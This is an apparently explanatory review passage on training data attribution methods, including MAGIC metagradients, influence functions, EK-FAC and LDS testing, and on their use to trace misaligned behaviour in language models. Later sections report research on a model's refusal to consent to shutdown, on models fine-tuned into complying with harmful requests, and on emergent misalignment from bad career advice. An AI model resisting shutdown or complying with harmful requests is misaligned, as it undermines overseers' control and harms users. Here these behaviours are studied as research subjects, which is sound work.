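MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, goes back to the retraining question and does not assume that training reaches a minimum. It fixes the starting values, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness. The training run then becomes a long but definite calculation that turns data weights into a behaviour. Its derivative is the metagradient, and the entry for each example is that example's influence score. The prediction for new data weights is still a straight line:

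f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ ψₖ(wₖ − 1)

Here f(1) is the behaviour of the model trained with every data weight set to 1. Only the method for computing the scores ψₖ has changed.

Write sₜ for the state of training after t steps. It contains the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps. Each step computes the next state from the current one and the data weights, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w), until the run ends at s_T. MAGIC goes through the steps in reverse:

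1. At the end of the run, set Δ_T = ∇φ(s_T), the sensitivity of the behaviour to the final state.
2. For each step t from T − 1 back to 0, compute βₜ = (∂hₜ/∂w)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁. This is the effect that the data weights have on the behaviour through that step.
3. Carry the sensitivity back one step, with Δₜ = (∂hₜ/∂sₜ)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁.
4. Add up all the βₜ. The total is the list of influence scores.

In plain gradient descent, a step subtracts η times the weighted gradients of the current batch of examples from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. The recursion then becomes

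contribution of example k at step t = −η ∇Lₖ(θₜ)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁

Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ) Δₜ₊₁

where Hₜ is the Hessian of that batch's loss. An example contributes only at the steps that use it. Curvature still enters the calculation, but nothing has to be inverted.

A two-step example shows the difference from the old formula. The model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and η is 0.5. The first step uses example A, with loss (θ − 1)²/2, and moves θ to 0.5. The second uses example B, with loss (θ − 3)²/2, and moves θ to 1.75. The behaviour is the final value of θ, so Δ₂ = 1, and B's score is −0.5 × (0.5 − 3) × 1 = 1.25. Going back one step gives Δ₁ = 0.5, so A's score is −0.5 × (0 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.25.

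Removing A should therefore lower the final θ to 1.5, and rerunning the two steps without A gives exactly that. The old formula, applied to the stopped model, gives A a score of −0.375 and predicts that θ will rise. That direction would be correct if training continued to the minimum, where θ is 2 with A and 3 without it. In this short run, however, A pulls θ upwards from 0.

MAGIC is still a first-order method. It predicts that removing both examples will leave θ at 0.25, but the true value is 0, because nothing is left to move the parameter. Its scores also apply to only one training run. If B comes before A, the parameter goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 1.25, and A's score changes from 0.25 to −0.25. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from existing attribution methods also changed greatly when only the order of the training data differed. One example scored high when it came early in training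 and much lower when it came later.

### How the old formula fits in

The two calculations agree when training runs for long enough near a minimum. Suppose that the loss has constant curvature c in some direction and an example has a constant gradient g. Differentiating through T steps shows that giving the example more weight moves the parameters by

−g × (1 − (1 − ηc)ᵀ) / c

where the superscript T is the number of steps. If c is positive and the learning rate is not too large, this approaches −g/c as T grows, which is the old formula. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, show that influence functions emerge as such a limit even without assuming a bowl-shaped loss.

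The table compares the calculations for 100 steps with η = 0.1. Positive numbers mean that the parameters move in a direction that reduces the example's loss.

| Curvature | Old formula, no damping | Old formula, λ = 0.1 | Through 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.90 | 9.95 |
| 0 | Undefined | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| −0.001 | −1,000 | 10.10 | 10.05 |

A short run cannot move the parameters far, even in a flat direction. Damping approximates this limit, and here λ = 0.1 works well because it equals 1/(ηT). In a real network, the curvature and gradients change throughout training, so no single λ can reproduce the effect of the whole run.

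### Memory and smoothness

Going through training backwards requires the state at every step, in reverse order. Saving every intermediate calculation would take terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save only a few states and recover the others by rerunning parts of training, which works because the run is deterministic. For a run of 1,024 steps split repeatedly into four parts, their algorithm needs roughly 20 saved states and repeats the training steps about six times in all.

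Computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 classifier that Ilyas and Engstrom used. This gives every training example a score for one behaviour. Each additional behaviour needs another metagradient, although later work spreads a limited number of metagradient computations over many behaviours.

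An exact derivative is useful only if it changes slowly. A straight line can predict the effect of changing a data weight if doubling a small change roughly doubles the effect. When the effect changes erratically, the slope at one point is almost no help in predicting what removing an example would do. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training procedures often give metagradients that are infinite or unhelpful.

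They therefore devised a test for smoothness that trains a model three times: with no change to the data, with a small change, and with that change doubled. The test checks whether each parameter keeps moving in the same direction as the change grows, and gives a score between −1 and 1. For ResNet-9, a small image network, they improved smoothness by widening the network, scaling down its outputs, and normalising values before the nonlinear operations instead of after. These changes reduced accuracy slightly.

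Language models need adjustments too. Their usual optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The square root function is very steep near zero, so Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the root. They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the attributed run can be enough to make that run smooth, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

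A developer investigating a model that has already misbehaved may not have trained it this way. Retraining with a smoother procedure produces a different model, and the developer would first have to check whether it also misbehaves. Fine-tuning is easier in this respect because it starts from a pretrained model.

### How well the exact derivative predicts

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It tests predictions against retraining as follows:

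1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction of the examples.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and measure the behaviour.
3. Predict the same behaviours by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, and average it over many test examples.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order is no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on ResNet-9 with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and on Gemma-2B, an openly released language model from Google. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction-following examples and predicted its loss on multiple-choice questions. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured the same exact derivative on ResNet-9 and on a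 language model with 92 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories. They retrained 300 models for each fraction removed and repeated the test with several random seeds.

| Source | Model | LDS with 1% removed | LDS with 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | – |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | 0.97 | – |
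| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | 92M language model, fine-tuning | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Earlier methods scored only 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data removed, and on Gemma-2B they did no better than guessing. The comparison included TRAK and EK-FAC, an approximation to the curvature that takes little compute. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, which the LDS does not measure, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

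MAGIC uses the same kind of straight-line estimate as the earlier methods, so the straight line cannot have been the main source of their error for small random removals. Much of that error came from using the wrong slope.

### One model or the average model

Part of the gap may also arise because the methods predict different things. MAGIC fixes the seed and predicts one specific model, so variation between training runs doesn't add to its error. TRAK and EK-FAC predict the average behaviour of models trained on the data, but this test compared their predictions with one specific run.

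Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much this can matter. They compared the variance between seeds with the variance that comes from the choice of data. If their ratio is r and each measurement averages R retrainings, noise divides the correlation by √(1 + r/R). Even a perfect prediction of the average therefore cannot reach 1:

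| Model and data | Ratio r | Highest correlation, one retraining | Highest correlation, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

These limits do not apply directly to the test of MAGIC, because the ratio depends on the training procedure and on how much data is missing. But they show that, for a method that predicts averages, 0.25 on CIFAR-10 is better than it looks next to MAGIC's 0.96.

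Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds gives an estimate for the average model, but takes several times the computation. An average does not determine what any one run would have done, and it can hide behaviour that a developer cares about. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that some training examples change the spread of outcomes without changing the mean. For instance, the rate of misaligned answers would average 45% if a dataset made every model misaligned in 45% of its answers, or if it made half the models misaligned in 90% and left the rest harmless.

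### Curvature remains

Once the slope is exact, the remaining error in a deterministic run comes from the curvature of f, apart from rounding error. It generally grows with the amount of data removed. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC became less accurate as they increased the fraction removed towards 20%, and Chen and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 0.91 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 as the fraction rose from 1% to 5%. Bae and colleagues had earlier found that the straight-line approximation's error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

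The small language model showed no such decline. Its fine-tuning started from a fixed pretrained model and used a small dataset, so the parameters probably changed too little for the curvature to matter much. This is encouraging for the career-advice case, where the developer also wants to explain a short fine-tuning run. However, Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of their examples, four times the largest fraction that Chen and colleagues tested. The story experiment also measured a much simpler behaviour, the log-probability of the single token after a passage.

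### Random removal and targeted removal

The LDS removes examples at random, whereas an investigator removes those with the highest scores. Random removal rarely takes out the combinations of examples that cause problems. Suppose two near-identical texts teach a model the same harmful behaviour. Removing 1% of the data at random takes out both texts in only about one subset in 10,000, and removing 5% does so in about one in 400. A test with 300 retrainings may therefore never remove both, even though they are likely to have similar scores and appear together at the top of an investigator's list.

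Heidari and colleagues list MAGIC among the methods that add up fixed scores and therefore miss joint effects. Such methods do well on the LDS when joint effects are rare in the random subsets, or when these effects are about equal across all the subsets and leave their order unchanged.

The size of the effect also matters. If 5,000 training examples have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores of 50 random examples typically add up to about 7 in either direction, because positive and negative scores largely cancel. The 50 highest scores add up to about 133. Removing those examples therefore has a predicted effect about 19 times larger than a typical removal in the test, although both remove 1% of the data.

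Suppose also that removing examples with a total score of x lowers the behaviour by x − 0.005x². For a random subset with x = 7, the correction is only about 0.25. The true effect increases with x across the range that random subsets cover, so the LDS is 1. For the top 50, the predicted fall is 133, but the true fall is about 45. If the correction had the opposite sign, the true fall would be about 222. High-scoring examples all change the behaviour in the same direction and often resemble one another, so their interactions can add up instead of cancelling.

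A high LDS does not even guarantee that a method has found the most influential examples. Chen and colleagues prove that, for random subsets of a fixed size, the ordinary correlation between two sets of summed scores equals the correlation between the individual scores. In the imaginary dataset, a method could give the 50 most influential examples a score of zero and get all the others exactly right. If the effects of the examples simply added together, its predictions would still correlate with the truth at about 0.96. MAGIC avoids this error because it computes every score exactly, but an approximation with an excellent LDS could still miss the most influential examples.

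Removing the examples in stages and recomputing the derivative after each stage can limit the curvature error. Engstrom and colleagues used similar repeated steps to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B. At each step they computed the metagradient, then changed how often a random portion of the examples appeared, in the direction the derivative indicated. Compared with training on all the data, training on the chosen data raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge. The derivative can therefore guide deliberate changes to the data as well as predict the effects of random ones.

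Removing a fifth of the 5,900 pieces of career advice in 20 stages would take about as much compute as 60 to 100 fine-tuning runs. Recomputing the derivative after every removal would require 1,180 metagradients, or about as much compute as 3,540 to 5,900 runs. The search could still select examples that matter only for the questions used to compute φ. Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of this overfitting when they adjusted about 270,000 examples to suit a handful of test samples.

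## What is lost when attribution is scaled to large language models?

An influence score multiplies three quantities: the gradient of the behaviour, the inverse of the Hessian and the gradient of a training example. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10^18 entries. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take two million terabytes, and inverting it directly would take around 10^27 operations. The gradient of one example has a billion entries and takes up two gigabytes. The gradients of the 5,900 pieces of career advice would take up about 12 terabytes, and those of ten million pretraining texts would take up about 20,000 terabytes.

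Calculating the gradients for an entire pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat the work for every behaviour. Saving the gradients to disk doesn't help, because loading one takes longer than computing it again, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Practical methods therefore replace the Hessian, the gradients or the corpus with something smaller.

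### A smaller Hessian

LiSSA, the method that Koh and Liang used for larger models, never writes the Hessian down. It starts from the gradient of the behaviour, v, and repeats

r ← v + (I − α(G + λI)) r

where α is a small step size, λ is the damping and G stands in for the Hessian. Once r settles, α times r is the product of the damped inverse and v. Each repetition costs at least as much as computing a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of them, and the calculation starts afresh for every behaviour.

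EK-FAC fits a compact approximation to the curvature once and reuses it for every behaviour. It starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters, and so omits the curvature of the network itself. G never has negative curvature, so damping always makes it invertible. EK-FAC then handles each layer separately, which leaves out how a change to one layer alters the effect of a change to another.

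Within a layer, the method exploits the structure of the gradient. Let a be the layer's inputs for one token and s the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, for a next token drawn from the model's own predictions. The gradient of the layer's weights contains every product of an entry of a and an entry of s. K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, approximates the layer's curvature as

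average of (aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ) ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of ssᵀ)

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. This is exact if a and s vary independently. Suppose instead that a layer has one input and one output, and that a² and s² are both 2 for half the tokens and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature is 2, but K-FAC gives 1 × 1 = 1.

EK-FAC keeps the axes of K-FAC's approximation but measures the actual curvature along each one, which gives the correct value of 2 in this example. In a real layer, the axes are only approximate, and EK-FAC discards any curvature that links one axis to another. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these approximations reduce the curvature matrix from 280 trillion entries to 50 million stored numbers, three times the number of weights.

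Many implementations also leave out some of the weights. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* computed its scores from the MLP weights only. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of this choice on a model with about 1.6 million such parameters. Leaving out the attention weights, a quarter of the total, lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. It made each comparison about a quarter faster but hardly shortened the initial fitting.

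### Smaller gradients

Random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which might reduce each one from a billion numbers to 4,096. Inner products between gradients stay roughly the same, and the compressed gradients of ten million texts take up 82 gigabytes. TRAK combines this projection with a linear approximation of the network and averages over several trained models. LoGra projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, so it never forms the full gradient.

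The projection adds noise, which matters most when a search covers many texts. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, the similarity between two gradients, measured from −1 to 1, is typically off by about 0.016. Among ten million unrelated texts, the highest similarity would be about 0.08 by chance alone. A relevant text with a true similarity of 0.03 would typically rank below some 270,000 unrelated texts. Projection also mixes steep and gentle directions of the loss, so inverting the compressed curvature matrix cannot fully separate them.

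Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and scores an example by how closely its gradient matches that of the behaviour. Suppose the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, and the behaviour responds equally to both. One text has a gradient of 10 in the steep direction, and another has a gradient of 3 in the gentle one. Gradient similarity ranks the first text higher, by 10 to 3. Dividing by curvatures of 100 and 1 gives 0.1 and 3, so the second text has 30 times the influence of the first. In a language model with 810 million parameters, the sequences that ranked highest by gradient similarity had no noticeable relationship to the behaviour under study.

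Some methods also rescale every gradient to the same length, so that a few texts with huge gradients cannot dominate the ranking. TrackStar does this after projecting the gradients and correcting them for an estimate of the curvature. The scores then measure only how well an example's gradient aligns with the behaviour's, not how large it is, so their sum no longer predicts the effect of removing a group of examples. Rescaling can also favour very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the sources of facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

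A different shortcut is to score only the adapter weights, the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter 32 columns wide has 1/64 as many parameters. The shortcut loses nothing if the developer fine-tuned with LoRA, because no other weights changed, but it loses information if fine-tuning changed all the weights or if the question is about the pretraining data.

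### Ten million texts and 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, extended the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers looked for pretraining sequences that raised the log-probability of a given reply, such as a refusal to consent to being shut down.

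At first they reduced the search by keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and reply. This takes little compute, but it excludes texts that express related ideas in different words.

Their alternative was to scan unfiltered data and share the computation among many behaviours. A training gradient doesn't depend on the behaviour, so the researchers computed each one once and compared it with many behaviour gradients held in memory. To make these fit, they compressed each layer's behaviour gradient, already multiplied by the inverse curvature, into a product of matrices only 32 columns wide. This compression hardly changed the scores.

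The researchers scanned at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens, or about five billion tokens, which would be a thousandth of a five-trillion-token corpus. The unscanned part matters because a few sequences score far higher than the rest. For three of the behaviours, including the refusal to be shut down, the fitted distribution of high scores had an infinite standard deviation. If that pattern continued, scanning 100 times as many sequences would typically raise the top score at least tenfold.

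The estimated influence was spread across many training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the behaviour. For each of the eight behaviours plotted for the largest model, the researchers estimated that adding any single sequence would multiply the reply's probability by less than 2.7. They also excluded sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether those scores were errors.

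The researchers did not check these results by retraining without the sequences they had found. On small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, they compared their scores with the proximal Bregman response, which describes a small change to the finished model. EK-FAC matched this response about as well as LiSSA did, in far less time, and better than gradient similarity did. This supports using EK-FAC to compute the formula, but it doesn't show that the top sequences caused the replies. For the larger models, even EK-FAC's match with the proximal Bregman response is extrapolated from these smaller ones.

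### Do influence functions work on language models?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In one test, they used LoRA to fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on a mixture of harmless instructions and 20 harmful ones. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests when trained without the harmful examples, and with about 90% when trained with them, even when they made up only 8% of the data. The harmful examples as a group therefore caused the change, so a good attribution method should identify them.

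The table shows how often the top-scoring training example for a harmful answer from Llama 2 was itself harmful. DataInf is a fast approximation, designed for LoRA, to the influence score. Representation similarity compares the model's internal representations of the training example and the answer, and doesn't estimate influence.

| Method | 20 harmful examples out of 40 | 20 harmful examples out of 250 |
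|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 8% |

Gradient similarity and LiSSA did far worse than chance when harmful examples were rare. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could produce this result. Redundancy may also contribute, since removing one harmful example leaves 19 others that have much the same effect on the model.

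Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to damping. They prove that when the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so it adds little to gradient similarity. This explanation is incomplete, because damping outweighs the curvature correction only in flat directions. It hardly changes the correction in sharply curved directions, where training gradients tend to lie.

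They also point out that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, although only the harmful data changed the model's safety. But an influence score for a behaviour depends on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance. The experimental results are more persuasive than these explanations, though the experiments do not cover EK-FAC. The success of representation similarity also does not help with emergent misalignment, where the harmful answer and the training data that caused it can be about entirely different subjects.

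### Retraining small language models from scratch

The most direct test is to remove high-scoring texts and pretrain again. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena with models of 67 million parameters. They trained five models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence using EK-FAC with rescaled training gradients. The behaviour they traced was the model's preference for a grammatical sentence over a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

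For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) from the rest. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies. They trained each new model with the same starting values and data order as the original.

Targeted removal lowered accuracy on unseen sentence pairs more than random removal in all 75 combinations of model and phenomenon. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs lowered accuracy less than targeted removal did. Removing the top sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by only 0.3 points.

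These results are good evidence that approximate scores can find groups of pretraining texts that matter, including texts that a keyword search would miss. They are weaker evidence about individual sentences, because each test removed 60,000 at once. Dai and colleagues also tested only whether the ranking beat random choice, not whether the scores predicted the size of the loss.

Sindlinger and colleagues started from known sources instead. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and studied four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts. Their procedure had four steps:

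1. Use a filter to find the sentences that contain the phenomenon or mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score a sample of about five million sentences and count how many of the top ten come from the removed set.

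Filtering had a large effect on some grammar. At 5.6 billion tokens, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. Facts were harder to remove. Accuracy on them fell by only 3.7 points for the model trained on public-domain and openly licensed texts (52 usable facts) and 3.2 points for one trained on Wikipedia (261 usable facts).

The scores recovered some properties much better than others. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. The figure was at most 51% for two other grammatical phenomena and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% on the openly licensed texts and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was always the weakest. BM25, the search-engine formula, found the reflexives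 every time because they contain a small set of recognisable words.

A result from outside the removed set may still be correct. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top results for facts mentioned only one of the two names, and a model can learn from those too. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model did, because Sindlinger and colleagues retrained it after removing the sentences selected by their filter, rather than those selected by score. They also used only one random seed for each training budget.

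The rankings above compared each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on a minimally different wrong one, but an investigator may not be able to make that comparison. Scoring the correct answer alone worked about as well for facts and two of the phenomena, but not for reflexives or words such as "anymore".

### Sharing exact calculations

MAGIC avoids all these approximations to the curvature, but it needs a separate metagradient for each behaviour. Each metagradient takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so scoring 500 behaviours would take the compute of 1,500 to 2,500 runs. Chen and colleagues developed two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that share this computation across behaviours.

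Because differentiation is linear, the metagradient of a weighted sum of behaviours is the same weighted sum of their metagradients. One backward pass can therefore measure any weighted mixture of the 500 behaviours. After measuring, say, 50 mixtures, the method approximates each behaviour's scores by the closest combination of those 50 results. Finding that combination takes one additional forward pass per mixture. The method loses any part of a behaviour's influence pattern that the mixtures do not capture.

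The methods differ in how they choose the mixtures. MAGE chooses them to capture as much of the total influence as possible, so behaviours with large scores dominate. SPELL rescales the behaviours to count equally, which suits the LDS because the LDS is an average over behaviours. The table gives the LDS for 500 behaviours when Chen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the data.

| Method | Backward passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 92M language model, fine-tuning |
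|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL reaches a little under 40% of MAGIC's score with 10% of the full budget, and about 50% with 20%. Choosing better mixtures would help only somewhat. Even when Chen and colleagues used the exact scores to choose 100 nearly ideal mixtures, the LDS was only 0.52 for the image model and 0.61 for the language model. The influence patterns of different behaviours evidently have too little in common for a few mixtures to represent them all.

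If φ combines the answers to all 44 questions into one number, a single metagradient gives every example's exact score for that number, so a developer investigating emergent misalignment may not need to share anything. Sharing is useful when the developer wants to know which examples affected each answer separately.

### Predicting any deletion from stored training runs

MAGE and SPELL still require the analyst to choose the behaviours before the expensive calculation, and they still add up the effects of individual examples. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, removes both restrictions. The method works as follows:

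1. Choose k random directions in the space of data weights, using complex numbers.
2. Run training once along each direction, and carry every quantity's derivatives up to order s through the calculation.
3. Store the k resulting models with their derivatives.
4. When somebody names a behaviour and a set of examples to delete, evaluate the behaviour on the stored models, weight each result by how closely its direction matches the deleted set, and combine the results.

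The higher derivatives contain the interactions between examples that a first-order estimate leaves out. More computation can therefore keep reducing the error, whereas the error of a purely additive estimate cannot fall below a certain level.

Gunn's guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Expand f in powers of the amounts by which the data weights fall below 1, and let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the collection of all coefficients of order r, so that T⁽¹⁾ contains the individual effects and T⁽²⁾ the effects of pairs. The function f is α-stable if

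‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

where ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. For the bound to be finite at every B, the coefficients must eventually shrink faster than any exponential. The prediction for deleting up to d examples then has an error of at most ε × α(4√d), with probability at least 1 − δ. Training, storage and prediction each cost more than usual by a factor that grows roughly as log(1/δ)/ε².

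That factor doesn't depend directly on the size of the model or dataset, but it is large. With the constants in Gunn's proof, reaching ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 training runs, more than ten times as many as leaving out each piece of career advice in turn. In practice, far fewer may be enough. In a test on microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to generate names, Gunn used 500 directions and deleted the 18 training names that contain an "x". Adding second- and third-order terms to the first-order terms made the predicted loss on the name "max" more accurate.

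The coefficients of microgpt shrank quickly enough to suggest that the stability assumption holds for that model. Gunn did not study how α changes with more parameters or more data, so nobody knows whether the guarantee would be meaningful for a large model. The bound also weakens as the deleted set grows. When a fifth of the career advice is deleted, the bound depends on α at about 137.

The method predicts the effect of deleting a specified set of training examples, which is easier than finding the set responsible for a behaviour. With 500 directions and 5,900 examples, the noise in the first-order estimate for a single example would be more than twice the size of a typical score, so only examples with unusually large effects would stand out. A developer who already suspects a source could use the method directly, but one who doesn't would need another way to choose candidates.

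### Where retraining can still check a claim

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat, so a developer can delete the suspected career advice, fine-tune the same pretrained model again and compare the result with the result of deleting random examples. A poor approximation then wastes some effort but need not lead to a false conclusion.

Attribution claims about pretraining are much harder to test by retraining. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 5.6 billion tokens takes about 10^19 operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens takes nearly 18,000 times as many, and frontier models take far more. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for their entire project, including failed runs. At frontier scale, even one retraining to test a single claim would rarely be affordable, and averaging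 out chance would require several. Later studies of large models have not solved this problem. Sindlinger and colleagues describe one that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found a document supporting the relevant fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. This result measures how well the method retrieves relevant documents, rather than how removing them would affect the model.

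Computing the scores on a small model and applying them to a large one would take much less compute, but the available evidence is discouraging. For the refusal to be shut down, the top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model included passages about Anglican bishops in colonial America and coalition politics in Israel, which had words such as "continue" and "existing" in common with the reply. The top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model included a scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and wants the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

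Translation showed a similar change. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that English sequences had considerably more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the same exchange in larger models. If these scores are right, a small model's list would omit the texts that most influence a large one. However, both sets of scores are estimates that the researchers did not check by retraining. A proper test would retrain the large model without the small model's top texts. Until someone does this, a small model's scores are useful at best for choosing candidate texts.

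Outsiders usually cannot attempt attribution for commercial models, because most developers keep the pretraining data secret and many also withhold the parameters. Influence scores require both, and MAGIC also needs the training code, the order of the data and the starting parameter values. Fully open models such as OLMo are an exception. Somebody who fine-tunes a model with public weights has what they need to trace its behaviour to the fine-tuning data, but not to earlier training data. With the weights alone, an outsider can score texts from a public corpus. Those scores estimate how training on the texts would change the model, but they don't show whether the developer used them.

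## Has attribution found the data behind misaligned behaviour?

Several teams have tested attribution on misbehaving models. They scored the fine-tuning data, deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained the models. Such a test can show that the scores rank the examples correctly, that they predict how much the behaviour will change, or that deleting the examples removes the behaviour. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, deleting the top examples may change the behaviour only slightly even when the ranking is correct, and a crude ranking may be enough to remove the behaviour if the analyst deletes plenty of data.

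### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues scored the 5,900 pieces of bad career advice both by influence, computed with EK-FAC, and by gradient similarity, with every gradient rescaled to the same length. They then deleted a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B again, using four random initialisations and three data orders, for 12 runs per condition.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misalignment rate |
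|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | Almost unchanged |
| Highest influence scores | About 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Each rate is based on 440 answers from each of 12 runs, so its sampling error is about 0.7 points, not counting variation between runs. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 15 points between removing the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring data.

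Several simpler explanations also fail. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples so that every model trained for the same number of steps, and the results hardly changed. Ranking the examples by length or training loss gave little or no separation. Scores computed from only 22 of the 44 test questions worked about as well on the full set. Bad advice on car maintenance and education gave the same pattern. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity, so correcting for curvature made little difference here.

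These results are good evidence that the scores rank the examples in a meaningful order. However, deleting the 1,180 highest-scoring examples removed only five of the roughly 40 points that fine-tuning had added to the misalignment rate.

### How little data is enough

Deleting examples from the two ends of the ranking could give the same results if a few examples were very harmful, a few were protective and the rest were interchangeable. To test the middle as well, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score, split them into ten bins of 590, and trained a separate model on each bin. Training on the highest-scoring bin gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on 590 random examples, and training on the lowest-scoring bin gave a rate about 20 points lower. Across the whole list, the rate tended to fall with the score, though not at every step.

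Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples (295) made the model slightly more misaligned than fine-tuning on the full dataset. The choice of examples mattered much more at this size. One selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a selection of low-scoring examples gave only 20%. That is still far above the rate of under 5% before fine-tuning, so even low-scoring examples cause some misalignment.

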